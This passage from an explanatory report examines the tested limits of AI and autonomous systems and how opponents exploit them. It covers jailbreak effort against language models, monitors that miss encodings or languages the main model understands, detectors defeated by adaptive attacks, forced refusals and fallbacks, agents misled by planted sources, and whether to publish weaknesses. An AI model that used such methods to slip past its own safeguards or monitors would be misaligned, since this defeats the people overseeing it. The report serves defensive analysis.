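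That is real progress, but it covers only one pair of systems in one of the most heavily defended domains. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by the leader of AISI's attack team, put the jailbreaking effort at five hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. AISI also found that some systems answered certain malicious requests without a jailbreak. Some of the newer protection comes from separate models that monitor for one category of request, so a system can be well defended on one subject and weak on another.

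AISI attributes strong safeguards mainly to the effort developers put into them. It found that models' scores on a standard test of scientific knowledge accounted for only about 10% of the variation in their resistance to attack.

A more capable model can even be harder to monitor. AISI points out that an attacker may be able to converse with a strong model in a language or encoding that a weaker monitoring model doesn't understand. Wei and colleagues warned of this in 2023, arguing that safety mechanisms need to be as sophisticated as the model they protect. The problem is mismatched generalization between two systems, because the main model can work in a context that its monitor can't, even if the developer trained both carefully.

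AISI was still jailbreaking new models in 2026. It needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious hacking request OpenAI had supplied, according to The Decoder. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but AISI couldn't verify how well the final version worked. The difference between six hours and the earlier seven is no evidence that safeguards got weaker, because the two figures come from different subjects and different systems.

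Hours of expert effort may also become a less useful measure of how hard a system is to jailbreak. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Once jailbreaking is mostly automated, the cost of running the program may matter more than an expert's time.

FAR.AI estimated that an attacker using its toolkit could find a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 for $58, but would probably have to spend more than $14,000 to find one for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. The higher figure is an estimate for one toolkit, which deliberately omitted some attacks. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* reports that someone has since found a universal jailbreak that got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks. This doesn't contradict FAR.AI's report, because FAR.AI never claimed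 that no such attack existed.

These figures don't show whether the successful attacks used unfamiliar contexts. AISI and FAR.AI sensibly withhold the details to avoid helping attackers, so outsiders can't sort the newest jailbreaks into the two categories. The evidence for mismatched generalization therefore comes mostly from older or smaller models, and from attacks that the strongest models now largely resist.

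### Why language models differ from cars and weapons

A language model's contexts have no boundary that engineers can draw on a graph, as they can for an aircraft's flight envelope. FAR.AI's technical report *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) lists over 60 common jailbreaks. If an attacker could combine 60 techniques freely, there would be 1,770 possible pairs and 34,220 sets of three, before counting languages, subjects or long conversations. Many combinations would be useless, but a developer can't know which ones without testing them or finding a principle that rules them out.

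Wei and colleagues expected the number of contexts to grow as models improved, because safety training has to cover every new ability. This has been only partly true. Newer models can presumably read more ciphers than GPT-4 could, yet they are much better at refusing harmful requests written in them. Developers have evidently extended refusals faster than we would expect from the simplest version of the argument.

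Testing a language model also takes far less effort than testing a physical system. Wang and colleagues made 90 runs past altered road signs, whereas Bisconti and colleagues collected about 60,000 answers and FAR.AI ran several hundred thousand prompts. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes AISI's team sending thousands of automated prompts to a system that had refused a request, until it complied. An attack that works once in a thousand attempts may therefore be good enough for someone who can automate prompts, although it would be nearly useless to someone beside a road with a laser.

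Developers can also run far more tests on an AI system than a carmaker could run on a test track. OpenAI reported using over 700,000 hours of computing time on specialised chips to search for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6, equivalent to running a single chip for about 80 years.

The other advantage for developers is that a company running a model on its own servers can repair the model or its monitors for every user at once. By contrast, a lidar maker whose sensor scans in a predictable order may have to replace hardware in thousands of cars. Davies says AISI has found and reported attacks on OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems and worked with both companies to fix them. Central control also has a drawback, because until the repair arrives, the same universal jailbreak works for anyone who learns it.

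Open-weight models lack this advantage. AISI notes that a developer can't patch a model that other people run on their own computers, and that users can easily remove its trained refusals or switch off its monitors. Davies said in a talk that such models are about 15 times easier to break than closed ones. A developer can release a safer version, but users can keep running the old one.

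## What can defenders do once the limits are known?

Defenders can repair each weakness as they find it, but repairs take time, which an opponent can use to look for the next one. They can also have the system check whether it is operating outside the conditions it was validated for, give it a safe fallback, test it against people who keep changing their methods, and design it so that knowing its limits is less useful. These measures work well against chance failures but less well against an opponent, who may be able to evade the check or trigger the fallback on purpose.

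### Noticing the exit

Out-of-distribution detection checks whether an input, such as a picture or a sentence, resembles the ones engineers tested the system on. This is much harder than comparing a car's speed with a listed limit. A detector scores how unusual each input is, and if the score passes a threshold that engineers chose in advance, the system treats the input as outside its tested limits.

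The simplest score for flagging unfamiliar inputs is the system's own confidence. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, showed that classifiers tend to be less confident about unfamiliar inputs than familiar ones. This is only a tendency, and the Air Force's targeting program would probably have passed such a check because it was overconfident.

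Other detectors measure how far an input lies from the training examples in the model's internal representation. They can catch some conditions nobody thought to list, but not the hot day in the takeoff example, where every input looks normal.

Wherever engineers put the threshold, they trade missed exits from the envelope against false alarms. Suppose, with invented numbers, that scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 0 for ordinary inputs and on 3 for inputs outside the envelope. As in the earlier example, 100 of every 100,000 uses fall outside the envelope.

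| Threshold | Missed exits (out of 100) | False alarms (out of 99,900 ordinary uses) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 7 | about 6,700 |
| 2 | 16 | about 2,300 |
| 3 | 50 | about 135 |

At a threshold of 2, only about one alarm in 28 is real, and anyone responding to them will soon expect them to be false. The detector would still reduce failures. If every exit it catches ends harmlessly, the overall failure rate in the earlier example falls from 0.021% to about 0.004%.

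An opponent doesn't pick inputs at random, however. About 2% of the inputs outside the envelope score below 1, which is under every threshold in the table, and an opponent who finds one of them can use it repeatedly. If those inputs cause failures as often as the others, the failure rate under attack is still 20%. They may cause fewer, since a system can often handle an input that resembles its training data, but defenders can't count on that.

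In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested ten published methods for detecting deliberately altered images and got past all ten, mainly by designing attacks to fool the detector as well as the classifier. They worked with small images and could change every pixel, though RAND's study suggests that changing every pixel is often impractical in the field. The basic difficulty still applies to any detector, because an opponent can design attacks to manipulate its score too.

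Lowering the threshold leaves an opponent fewer inputs that avoid detection, but it also makes false alarms easier to cause. With the threshold at 3, an opponent has to raise the score of a typical ordinary input by three points to set off the alarm. At 1.5, half that increase is enough.

### When the fallback becomes the target

In the summer of 2023, activists from a San Francisco group called Safe Street Rebel began putting traffic cones on the bonnets of Waymo and Cruise robotaxis. The cars stopped, switched on their hazard lights and stayed there until someone removed the cone. The group opposed the expansion of robotaxi services and posted videos so that others could join in, while Waymo called the protests vandalism.

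The cars were arguably working correctly. A car with an unexplained object on its bonnet can't determine what its sensors are missing, so stopping is a sensible response. But it was also predictable, and the activists could trigger it with just a traffic cone, without needing a leaked document or a copy of the software.

Later incidents exploited other cautious rules. In September 2024 two men stood in front of a Waymo in San Francisco and demanded the passenger's phone number while the car waited for them to move. A human driver might have recognised the harassment and backed away. In 2025 a prankster, Riley Walz, had 50 people order Waymos to the same dead-end street at once. According to Walz, Waymo's fallback was to suspend pickups nearby until the next morning. In tests, the stereo-camera attack described earlier also forced a vehicle to brake.

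A stopped car is usually just a nuisance, but the harm depends on where it stops and what it does next. In October 2023, another driver's car knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco. The robotaxi hit the pedestrian and stopped. Its software had misjudged the type of collision, so it then tried to pull over and dragged the person about 20 feet. Pulling over is a reasonable fallback after a minor bump, but here it made the injuries worse. No adversary was involved, but the case shows that a fallback has limits of its own and needs testing as much as normal driving does.

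Calling a human has a different weakness, because only so many people are available to answer. In December 2025 a power cut knocked out traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo's cars can treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask remote staff to confirm. Waymo said afterwards that these requests had spiked and that the delays had added to congestion. Suppose a remote team can answer 100 requests a minute. It can keep up with 90, but at 150 the queue grows by 50 a minute, and 500 cars are waiting after ten minutes. A company can plan for the average rate as long as cars run into trouble independently. An opponent who could cause trouble for many cars at once would break that assumption, although nobody is known to have done this deliberately.

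Armies rely heavily on human approval, which may be a weaker safeguard than it looks. Witnesses told the US Congress in September 2026 that a person's approval may not be enough to keep AI-enabled military decisions under human control (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). A person who has only seconds to check a target, or who has just dealt with a run of false alarms, adds little protection. Russia makes this worse by sending decoys, partly to tire out the people on the other side.

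A language model's usual fallback is to refuse, and attackers can force that too. In *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword* (2024), Zhang, Xiong and Mao found short pieces of text that made one of Meta's safety filters block more than 97% of users' requests. This is harder than stopping a driverless car by putting a cone on it, because the attacker first needs a way to insert the text into other people's requests. An unnecessary refusal does little harm in casual conversation, but it matters more when a business has built a service on the model and that service stops answering customers.

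### When stopping is what the opponent wants

A fallback that stops the system at least keeps a robotaxi from hitting anyone, but in an air-defence system it lets the attack through. An opponent who can trigger that fallback therefore doesn't need to deceive the system any further.

A simple calculation shows why the same fallback can't suit both. Let *p* be the chance that acting would be a mistake, *W* the cost of acting wrongly, and *S* the cost of stopping when acting would have been right. Stopping is the better choice when:

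p > S / (S + W)

Suppose a car does 1 unit of harm by stopping unnecessarily and 1,000 by driving on when it should have stopped. It should stop whenever the chance that driving on is wrong exceeds about 0.1%. Now suppose an air-defence system does 10 units of harm by wasting an interceptor on a decoy and 1,000 by missing an attack. It should hold fire only if it is more than 99% certain that the target is a decoy. But if the object might be an airliner, and shooting one down does 10,000 units of harm, the system should hold fire once the chance that it is an airliner passes about 9%. These numbers are invented, and real harms are much harder to compare, but the example shows how an opponent could stop a well-designed defence without defeating its sensors, by making an attack look a little more like something the defender would never want to hit.

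The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, requires weapons to complete their attacks within a time frame, area and other conditions that match what commanders and operators intend. A weapon that can't do this must end the attack or get further input from its operator. The glossary lists jamming, spoofing and decoys among the causes of failure, and states that minimizing failure does not mean reducing risk as far as possible "by never engaging targets".

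A weapon near its tested limits can end its attack or ask the operator what to do. An enemy that jams the radio link removes the second option. If the enemy can also push the weapon to the edge of its limits, the weapon has to break off, which may be all the enemy wanted. But a weapon that carries on in unfamiliar conditions without an operator is more likely to hit the wrong thing.

An opponent may even want that to happen. In June 2026, Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to the Defense Secretary about plans to revise the directive. He warned that foreign adversaries might manipulate hastily fielded weapons into causing friendly fire or killing civilians, because the host country might then restrict American bases or flights (Gallego, 2026). He asked whether the Pentagon had assessed this risk, but cited no case of it happening. His reasoning is sound, though, so testers can't assume an enemy wants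 a weapon to miss.

The directive excludes autonomous cyber capabilities, but they raise the same dilemma. A defensive program that halts whenever its data are ambiguous leaves an intruder unopposed, while one that acts too freely can shut down the services it is supposed to protect. *SecODD* (Kang, Yun and Choi, 2026) proposed limits that change with the situation, borrowing the operational design domain (ODD) from cars. An organisation specifies which computers and accounts the software may act on, when it may act, how sensitive the data can be, and which responses it may use. The envelope is the set of approved combinations.

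In one worked example, the software may isolate a test machine on its own authority but may not revoke every credential across a customer account. Isolating a live server normally needs approval from two people, but the limits can temporarily widen to allow it if there are strong signs of ransomware and a recent attestation (a verifiable check of the system's state). The limits also narrow when the software has no current information about planned network changes, and it can then only propose actions.

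This gives the software more choices than acting or stopping. It is always in one of four states:

- It proposes an action and a person decides.
- It takes actions that it can quickly undo.
- It takes high-impact actions that people authorised in advance and must review afterwards.
- It halts, with its powers cut to a minimum.

Kang and colleagues also make human oversight measurable. They define it as the probability that a qualified person could override an action within a set time, given the software's state at that moment. An organisation estimates this probability from records of how quickly staff acknowledged alerts, whether the override channels worked and who was on call. This is an improvement on only noting that a human was "in the loop". During the San Francisco blackout, the equivalent probability for Waymo's remote staff presumably fell when the cars most needed their help.

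When limits depend on context, an opponent can attack the context. Someone who faked the signs of ransomware might get the software to cut off a healthy server, although the attestation requirement makes that harder. Someone who blocked the information about planned changes could restrict the software to making proposals. In the worked example, the software also cannot contain threats automatically during maintenance, so an intruder who learned the maintenance calendar would know when the defence has to wait for a person.

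Kang and colleagues recognise part of this problem and describe the logs and guardrails as targets too. They want operators to have at least two independent ways to halt the software, and any halt must reduce the software's powers without opening new routes for attack. But the proposal is untested. They apply it on paper to two imagined incidents and call the results illustrative. In one, the software mistakes an approved file transfer for ransomware and isolates a server that customers rely on. The analysis traces the error to an envelope that left out the transfer. That finding is useful for understanding accidents, but it is weak evidence about an intruder who deliberately manipulates the context.

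### Testing against opponents who adapt

Directive 3000.09 requires tests to provide "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will work in realistic conditions against "adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". The requirement covers autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further action by an operator, and semi-autonomous ones, which attack only targets that an operator has selected. The car standards, by contrast, leave most opponents out of the safety analysis.

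The Department of Defense requires three senior officials to approve most new types of autonomous weapon before formal development, and three to approve them again before they enter service. A modified version needs a new review if the expected countermeasures have changed so much that the old approval no longer covers it. Because this rule applies to new versions of a weapon, it is unclear whether a new enemy tactic alone would trigger a review. A separate clause requires monitoring for changes in the environment that call for more tests.

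The directive's weak point is the word "realistic", because somebody has to decide which countermeasures qualify. Few engineers would have listed somersaults or a cardboard box before the Marines tried them. The directive also doesn't specify how long the test team should get to look for weaknesses, how much it should know about the weapon, or what failure rate is acceptable. A program could comply by testing the weapon for one afternoon against decoys that everybody expected.

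The senior review also has a large gap because it exempts weapons that defend a base, ship or vehicle against sudden or massed attacks, as long as an operator supervises them and they target equipment. These are the systems most likely to face a hundred drones, a third of them decoys. The exemption makes sense because such defences have to react faster than a person can, and the testing requirement still applies to them. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can also waive the review for urgent military need. Outsiders can't tell how strictly the Pentagon applies these rules. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) describes the Pentagon as "largely unforthcoming" about which weapons have gone through the process.

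The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered a review every year after that. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) still described the update as pending in late July. The deadline passed on 3 September, and no revised text seems to have become public by early December, so the 2023 version is the latest public one.

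The memorandum tells agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", which worried Gallego. But it also requires military AI to be reliable, which it defines as working without failure "under given conditions", and robust, which includes maintaining a level of performance "outside intended operating conditions". These definitions roughly correspond to performance inside and outside a validated envelope. If the revised directive adopts this definition of robustness, testers would have to measure what happens beyond the limits as well as within them. The White House didn't say how far beyond, or how good the performance should be. It also ordered standard methods for testing national-security AI within 120 days, which might settle those questions, though the methods may be classified.

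Newer military systems make such tests harder to interpret. In June 2026 the Pentagon announced Agent Network, a set of AI agents that continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and present options to commanders, and promised "rigorous testing" of it. In *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) examined whether anyone can keep such a promise. They reviewed 240 documented testing practices and identified eight assumptions behind them, all of which AI agents weaken. These include the assumptions that testers can specify a system's inputs, that its behaviour is repeatable and that old test evidence stays valid.

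Testers can't list an agent's inputs in advance, because the agent chooses which sources to consult. It keeps a memory of earlier work, so it may behave differently today than it did when they tested it last month, even if nobody has updated it. Small errors can also build up, because each step provides the input for the next. An agent with a 99% chance of getting each step right would complete 50 steps in a row without a mistake only about 61% of the time. An opponent can try to plant something misleading in any source the agent might consult, which then has another chance to take effect at each step.

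Richard and colleagues conclude that a program can pass all its required tests without justifying confidence in how the system will behave in the field. They think testers can still support narrower claims, such as that a system works within a bounded mission envelope, that software enforces certain limits while it runs, or that results vary by a known amount between runs. They suggest setting conditions under which evidence expires and making a named person responsible for the remaining uncertainty. A newly observed enemy countermeasure would be an obvious example of such a condition. Their conclusions come from a literature review and expert interviews, not new experiments. They also leave open how well people can supervise such systems, which matters greatly if the fallback is to call a human.

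The best evidence that adaptive tests are worth the effort comes from language models. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues broke most of the 12 published defences they studied by tailoring attacks to each one, although the original papers for most of those defences had reported almost no successful attacks.

A failure rate over a fixed list of attacks means much less in an adaptive test, where the attacker learns from each attempt and repeats whatever works. The effort needed to find a working attack is more informative, as with the UK AI Security Institute's figures of 10 minutes and seven hours. A weapons tester could similarly report how many days a team needed to get past a detector, what it knew at the start and how much it spent. The result would apply only to teams with similar skills and tools.

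### Making knowledge of the limits worth less

Defenders can also accept that opponents will learn the limits, and can try to make that knowledge less useful. Changing the design can do more than keeping a model's details secret. Secrecy may help little, since RAND's study found that a complete leak gained an attacker only ten percentage points.

Defenders can combine several kinds of sensor, so that an opponent has to fool more than one. How much this helps depends on the rule for combining them. Suppose an attack fools any single sensor 30% of the time, and the sensors fail independently.

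| Rule for registering an object | Chance of hiding a real object | Chance of planting a false one |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 30% | 30% |
| Two sensors, either is enough | 9% | 51% |
| Two sensors, both must agree | 51% | 9% |
| Three sensors, two must agree | 22% | 22% |

With two sensors, each rule makes one attack harder but the other easier. An opponent who knows that either sensor alone can make a car brake will plant a false object instead of trying to hide a real one. A third sensor gives some protection against both attacks, but not much when each sensor is this weak, so adding sensors is a poor substitute for improving them. If an attack fooled each sensor only 5% of the time, the majority rule would cut the rate to 0.7%.

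Assuming that sensors fail independently also makes the defence look stronger than it is. *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR* (Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2021) describes a 3D-printed object whose shape hid it from cameras and LiDAR at once. The attack succeeded over 90% of the time against software that combined the two. Combining sensors also helps less at night, when a car may depend on its thermal camera alone.

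Engineers can leave a margin between the conditions they test and the conditions they permit. US regulations, for example, generally require an airliner's structure to withstand 1.5 times the greatest load expected in service. Similarly, a carmaker could test a system in rain up to a certain intensity but let it drive only in rain half as heavy. An opponent who pushes the car slightly past its permitted limit then reaches conditions that engineers have tested, and the car has time to carry out its fallback before conditions become dangerous. The takeoff component described earlier had the opposite of a margin, since aircraft used it at speeds above its specification.

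Margins cost money and make the system less useful, because it sits idle in conditions it could probably handle. They also work only for quantities that can be measured on a scale, such as rainfall. A request in Zulu isn't a measurable distance from a request in English, so a developer has no obvious way to leave a margin around the languages it tested. A margin on speed also doesn't protect against a factor that nobody measured.

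Unpredictability can help as well, as randomized lidar timing does against false objects.

The last option is to repair weaknesses quickly, so that knowledge of them soon goes out of date. Suppose a defender takes *R* days to notice and fix a weakness, and the opponent then takes *D* days to find another. The system is vulnerable for this share of the time:

R / (R + D)

If a defender takes 10 days to repair each weakness and the opponent then takes 30 days to find the next, the system is vulnerable 25% of the time. Halving the repair time reduces this to 14%. But if automated tools let the opponent find a new weakness in 3 days and each repair still takes 10, the figure rises to 77%. The UK AI Security Institute's automated jailbreaking technique suggests that this shift may already be under way for language models, although defenders can use the same tools to find weaknesses first.

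Before a weapon with AI enters service, Directive 3000.09 requires testers to confirm that its algorithms "can be rapidly reprogrammed on new input data", and officials to verify that this is fast enough to correct unintended behaviour in time. This makes sense in a war where a new paint scheme might work for only a few weeks. However, the directive doesn't specify how many days a repair may take, and repair depends on somebody noticing the failure, which a successful hiding attack may prevent.

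Careful testing also slows repair. The Department of Defense requires tests after each change to confirm that critical safety features still work, and every day spent on them counts toward *R*. A classifier released without them could recognise the enemy's new stripes but also fire on civilian vehicles with similar markings. An opponent might even try to cause this, because much of the new data comes from what the opponent chooses to show the sensors.

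The White House memorandum may add another delay. It tells agencies to make sure that no company can materially modify an AI system that troops depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. This protects the military from a supplier that might disable a system in wartime. But unless the contract approves urgent repairs in advance, a developer who can patch a hosted model for its other customers within hours may have to wait for permission to patch the military's copy.

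## In principle, does publishing the limits help or harm security?

Publishing a system's limits helps honest users stay within them and puts pressure on the maker to fix them, but it also shows opponents where to push. The case for publishing depends mainly on whether anyone can fix the weakness and how likely opponents are to learn of it anyway. It is strong when the maker can fix the weakness quickly and outsiders could easily find it, but much weaker when nobody can fix it and few opponents would find it alone.

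People have argued about this since the nineteenth century, mostly over ciphers, locks and software, and none of their arguments applies to AI without changes.

### Kerckhoffs's principle, and what the key would be

The best-known argument against relying on secrecy comes from *La cryptographie militaire*, an 1883 article in which Kerckhoffs listed six requirements for a military cipher. The second was that the system must not depend on secrecy and could fall into enemy hands without causing trouble. Security would rest instead on the key, a short piece of information shared by the sender and receiver. The third requirement was that they could remember the key without notes and change it at will.

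The French army used a code dictionary, and Kerckhoffs worried that if too many people held a copy, the enemy might capture one in any battle. He wanted a method the army could teach openly in its schools, even if neighbouring countries copied it. Engineers now call this idea Kerckhoffs's principle and its opposite "security through obscurity".

*Security by Obscurity*, a Princeton CITP blog post, argues that keys make better secrets than designs because people can use different keys in different places, which limits the damage when one leaks, and can calculate how hard a random key is to guess. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide to testing machine-learning defences, similarly accepts a secret in a defence if the defender can easily replace it and an attacker can't extract it by querying the system.

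By these standards, a tested limit is more like Kerckhoffs's code dictionary than a key. If people learn that a camera works poorly in heavy rain, its maker can't swap that weakness for a different one, and every camera of that model shares it. Anyone with access to the camera can also find the weakness by experiment. Finding a limit may not take many guesses, either. A 128-bit cipher key has about 3 × 10³⁸ possible values, whereas trying a request in 32 languages is equivalent to searching for a five-bit key.

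Researchers have tried to give AI systems secret keys. Taran, Rezaeifar and Voloshynovskiy (2018), in *Bridging machine learning and cryptography in defence against adversarial attacks*, proposed an image classifier whose defence is public except for the key. *Block-wise Image Transformation with Secret Key for Adversarially Robust Defense* (2020) describes another version, in which the key determines how software alters each picture before the model classifies it. Changing that key means retraining the model, while changing a cipher's key can be as simple as agreeing on a new word. The lidar chip that chooses random parameters for every laser shot comes closer to what Kerckhoffs had in mind. But even a perfect key of this kind would only stop attacks that depend on knowing it, and wouldn't help a camera see in the rain.

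Kerckhoffs's principle requires designers to build systems that stay secure even after an enemy learns how they work. It doesn't settle what to do about a system already in use that fails this requirement. An engineer can assume that the enemy knows a limit without publishing it.

Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, accept that hiding the design of a well-built system may make it harder to attack, but they object to relying on secrecy, partly because it creates a false sense of security. They also want developers to state what a system does not guarantee as carefully as what it does, so that anyone who thinks of a threat can check whether the design covers it. They found that AI researchers had paid less attention to these negative guarantees. This is a good argument for publishing a system's tested limits, but following it doesn't require publishing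 an attack.

### How much does each attempt teach an attacker?

Military secrecy has its own slogan, "loose lips sink ships", which seems to contradict Kerckhoffs. The law professor Peter Swire tried to reconcile the two views in 2004. As Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* summarizes the article, the answer depends on how much disclosure helps attackers and how much it helps defenders. Swire named the four combinations:

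| | Helps defenders little | Helps defenders a lot |
|---|---|---|
| **Helps attackers little** | Public domain | Open source |
| **Helps attackers a lot** | Military | Information sharing |

Whether publishing the limits helps or harms security depends a lot on whether attackers can try repeatedly. *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security* (Swire, 2001), an earlier draft, uses the example of a pit hidden under leaves. The pit may catch the first trespasser, but anyone who sees this happen will walk around it and can tell others where it is. The defender can restore the surprise by digging new pits and filling in old ones between attacks. A trespasser can walk past a hidden camera many times, however, without learning that it exists.

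Secrecy does less to protect a chatbot's weaknesses than to protect a monitor that quietly records suspicious requests, because an attacker sees every answer the chatbot gives and can pass on whatever works. The case for secrecy is less clear for weapons. An attacker whose drone disappears may never learn why, which favours secrecy. But an opponent who can make thousands of attempts a month, as Russia does with drones, may learn a lot even if each one reveals little.

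Defenders may also misjudge how fast attackers learn. In *Swire on Disclosure*, Shostack (2004) warned that this is harder to estimate than Swire allowed, and that a defender who guesses too low will make bad decisions. Shostack added that it's hard to know how well information flows through underground markets. Swire agreed in a comment that the amount of learning is often hard to estimate. AI developers have the same difficulty, especially if opponents test copies elsewhere, as criminals did with malware on AVCheck.

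In the mailing-list post *Re: Security & Obscurity*, Aitel (2004) objected that an attacker can run a program as many times as an attack needs. Swire answered that this isn't always possible when the program runs on someone else's computer. Aitel's point holds for open-weight language models, and Swire's holds for models that a company runs on its own servers.

In an earlier post, Aitel argued that physical and computer security were too different for a single model to cover both. People notice when someone steals a chair, but may not notice that someone has hacked their computer. AI blurs this distinction, because a physical attack that hides a vehicle from a drone can also go unnoticed.

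### Could secrecy make no difference?

Hiding a system's design makes its flaws harder for attackers to find, but it can hinder the people testing it for the defence just as much. Ross Anderson of Cambridge University proved in 2002 that under certain assumptions the two effects cancel out. Anderson, in *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)*, explains this with a standard model of software testing. After *t* hours of testing and repair, the rate at which further testing exposes flaws is roughly:

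K / t

After defenders have tested software openly for *t* hours, an attacker finds the remaining flaws at a rate of *K*/*t*, where *K* depends on how good the software was to begin with. Suppose secrecy makes every flaw λ times harder to find. The defenders' *t* hours then achieve only as much as *t*/λ hours of open testing, so they leave more flaws behind, which someone with full access would find at a rate of λ*K*/*t*. But the attacker lacks full access too, which divides the rate by λ and brings it back to *K*/*t*.

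For example, suppose *K* is 1 and defenders test an open system for 10,000 hours. An attacker then needs about 10,000 hours to find a flaw. If secrecy makes flaws four times harder to find, the same testing achieves only as much as 2,500 hours on the open system. Someone with full access could find a flaw in about 2,500 hours, but an attacker without it needs four times as long, which is again about 10,000 hours.

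The proof assumes that a system has many independent flaws, that testers find them at random, and that someone fixes each flaw as soon as it is found. It also assumes that most of the defenders' testing is as difficult as the attackers' work. If a maker's staff do all the testing with full access and only attackers lack it, secrecy does make the attackers λ times slower. Anderson answered that, for commercial software, tens of thousands of outside testers soon contribute far more than a few dozen employees. A popular chatbot also has many outside users, some of whom report problems. A weapon has hardly any, so its maker loses little useful testing by keeping it secret.

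AI weaknesses often aren't independent either. A model that answers harmful requests in one little-used language may well do so in others. Anderson warned that related flaws can make a system brittle, citing the processors that banks used to protect cash-machine PINs. Outsiders mostly ignored them for years. After researchers published the first attacks in late 2000, others soon found many more, and the technology became largely ineffective. But related flaws can also help defenders if one repair fixes them all, and developers seem to have done something like this with requests written in cipher.

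Having many unrelated flaws favours the attacker for a different reason. Anderson imagines a system with a million flaws, each of which would take a billion hours to find on average. An attacker needs to find only one, which takes about 1,000 hours. A defender who tests for a million hours finds about 1,000 flaws, so the chance that these include the one the attacker found is roughly 0.1%.

Anderson cites what he calls a "disturbing argument" by the security researcher Eric Rescorla that publishing and fixing such flaws could do net harm. Fixing one flaw hardly makes a system safer when so many remain, and attackers can easily exploit the published flaw in every unpatched copy. If language models have a nearly endless supply of unrelated jailbreaks, Rescorla's argument applies to them too, particularly to open-weight models, whose old versions stay in use.

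### Who looks for the flaws?

The newest argument for openness comes from Park and Park (2026), who modelled how hackers choose which systems to examine in *The False Allure of "Security by Obscurity"*. In the model, good hackers report what they find, while bad ones exploit or sell it. Examining a closed system brings burdens that examining an open one doesn't, such as extra work or the risk of a lawsuit. Bad hackers usually gain more from a discovery, so they are more willing to accept those burdens.

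Suppose 80 good hackers and 20 bad ones, all equally skilled, are interested in examining a system. If nothing deters them and they all examine it, there is a 20% chance that a bad hacker finds a flaw first. If the system is closed, and being harder to examine deters 70 of the good hackers but only 5 of the bad ones, that chance rises to 60%, because 15 of the 25 remaining hackers are bad.

Park and Park proved that when there are enough hackers, bad ones are more likely to win the race in a closed system than in an open one. This holds in every equilibrium, meaning every state in which no hacker would gain by choosing differently. The number of hackers needn't be large. If an average of five examine a system, the chance that nobody does is under 1%. They found that the result doesn't necessarily hold if examining even an open system takes everyone a little effort, though they expect it to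 hold in practice.

The proof covers the race to find a flaw but not what happens afterwards. Park and Park assume that good hackers get flaws fixed, but also note that AI tools now find software flaws faster than people can repair them. They argue that this could strengthen their result, because good hackers would have less reason to look if nobody acts on their reports. Slow repair also weakens the case for openness because a good hacker who finds a flaw first protects nobody if it isn't fixed.

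The model supports letting outsiders examine a system whose weaknesses are still unknown. It applies less well when a maker has already measured a weakness and is deciding whether to announce it, because there is no longer a race to find that weakness first.

### Why AI may differ from software

In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) argued that AI researchers had borrowed their views on openness too readily from computer security. In 2019, OpenAI had delayed releasing its text generator GPT-2 because of concerns about misuse. Critics responded with arguments familiar from software, such as that attackers could easily build their own version. Two master's students did replicate GPT-2, partly to show that withholding it was futile.

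Shevlane and Dafoe pointed out that publishing software flaws often works well because the flaws are easy to repair. Programmers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and computers install it automatically. Shevlane and Dafoe contrasted this with a 2003 paper that showed how to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key. The computer security researcher who wrote it knew of no simple and fully effective remedy except replacing the whole master-key system. Locksmiths called the researcher irresponsible.

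Shevlane and Dafoe argued that misuse of AI often resembles the case of physical locks, where weaknesses are hard to fix. Criminals had already used artificial speech to impersonate a chief executive on the telephone. The vulnerability they exploited was that people recognise one another by voice, which is useful and very hard to change. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publication would harm security on balance in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than in computer security.

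This conclusion is about research that helps people use AI to attack others, though people sometimes cite it as if it were about flaws in AI systems. The same framework applies to those flaws, but the answer can change. A hosted language model is about as easy to repair as a website, while lidar hardware and open-weight models already in use are harder to repair, more like locks.

Shevlane and Dafoe also describe a "Goldilocks zone" of attackers who benefit most from publication because they are skilled enough to use a discovery but not to make it themselves. Secrecy can therefore still be useful even if a capable government would discover the weakness anyway. The harm from publishing depends on how many less capable opponents there are and how much damage they could do.

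They reject the common defence that another research group will soon publish the same result, because if every group reasons this way, all of them publish. They suggest that researchers instead ask what decision they would want the whole field to make.

### A comparison with invented numbers

A simple formula puts these arguments together. It is a deliberate simplification, and all its numbers are invented:

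Expected harm = A × p × (1 − f) + M

Here *A* is the harm from a successful attack, *p* is the chance that opponents learn the limit, *f* is the chance that someone fixes it first, and *M* is the harm from honest users who stray outside the limit.

Let *A* be 100. If the maker publishes the limit, suppose opponents almost certainly learn it (*p* = 0.9), but publicity raises the chance of a timely repair (*f* = 0.5) and most users stay inside the limit (*M* = 5). The expected harm is 100 × 0.9 × 0.5 + 5 = 50.

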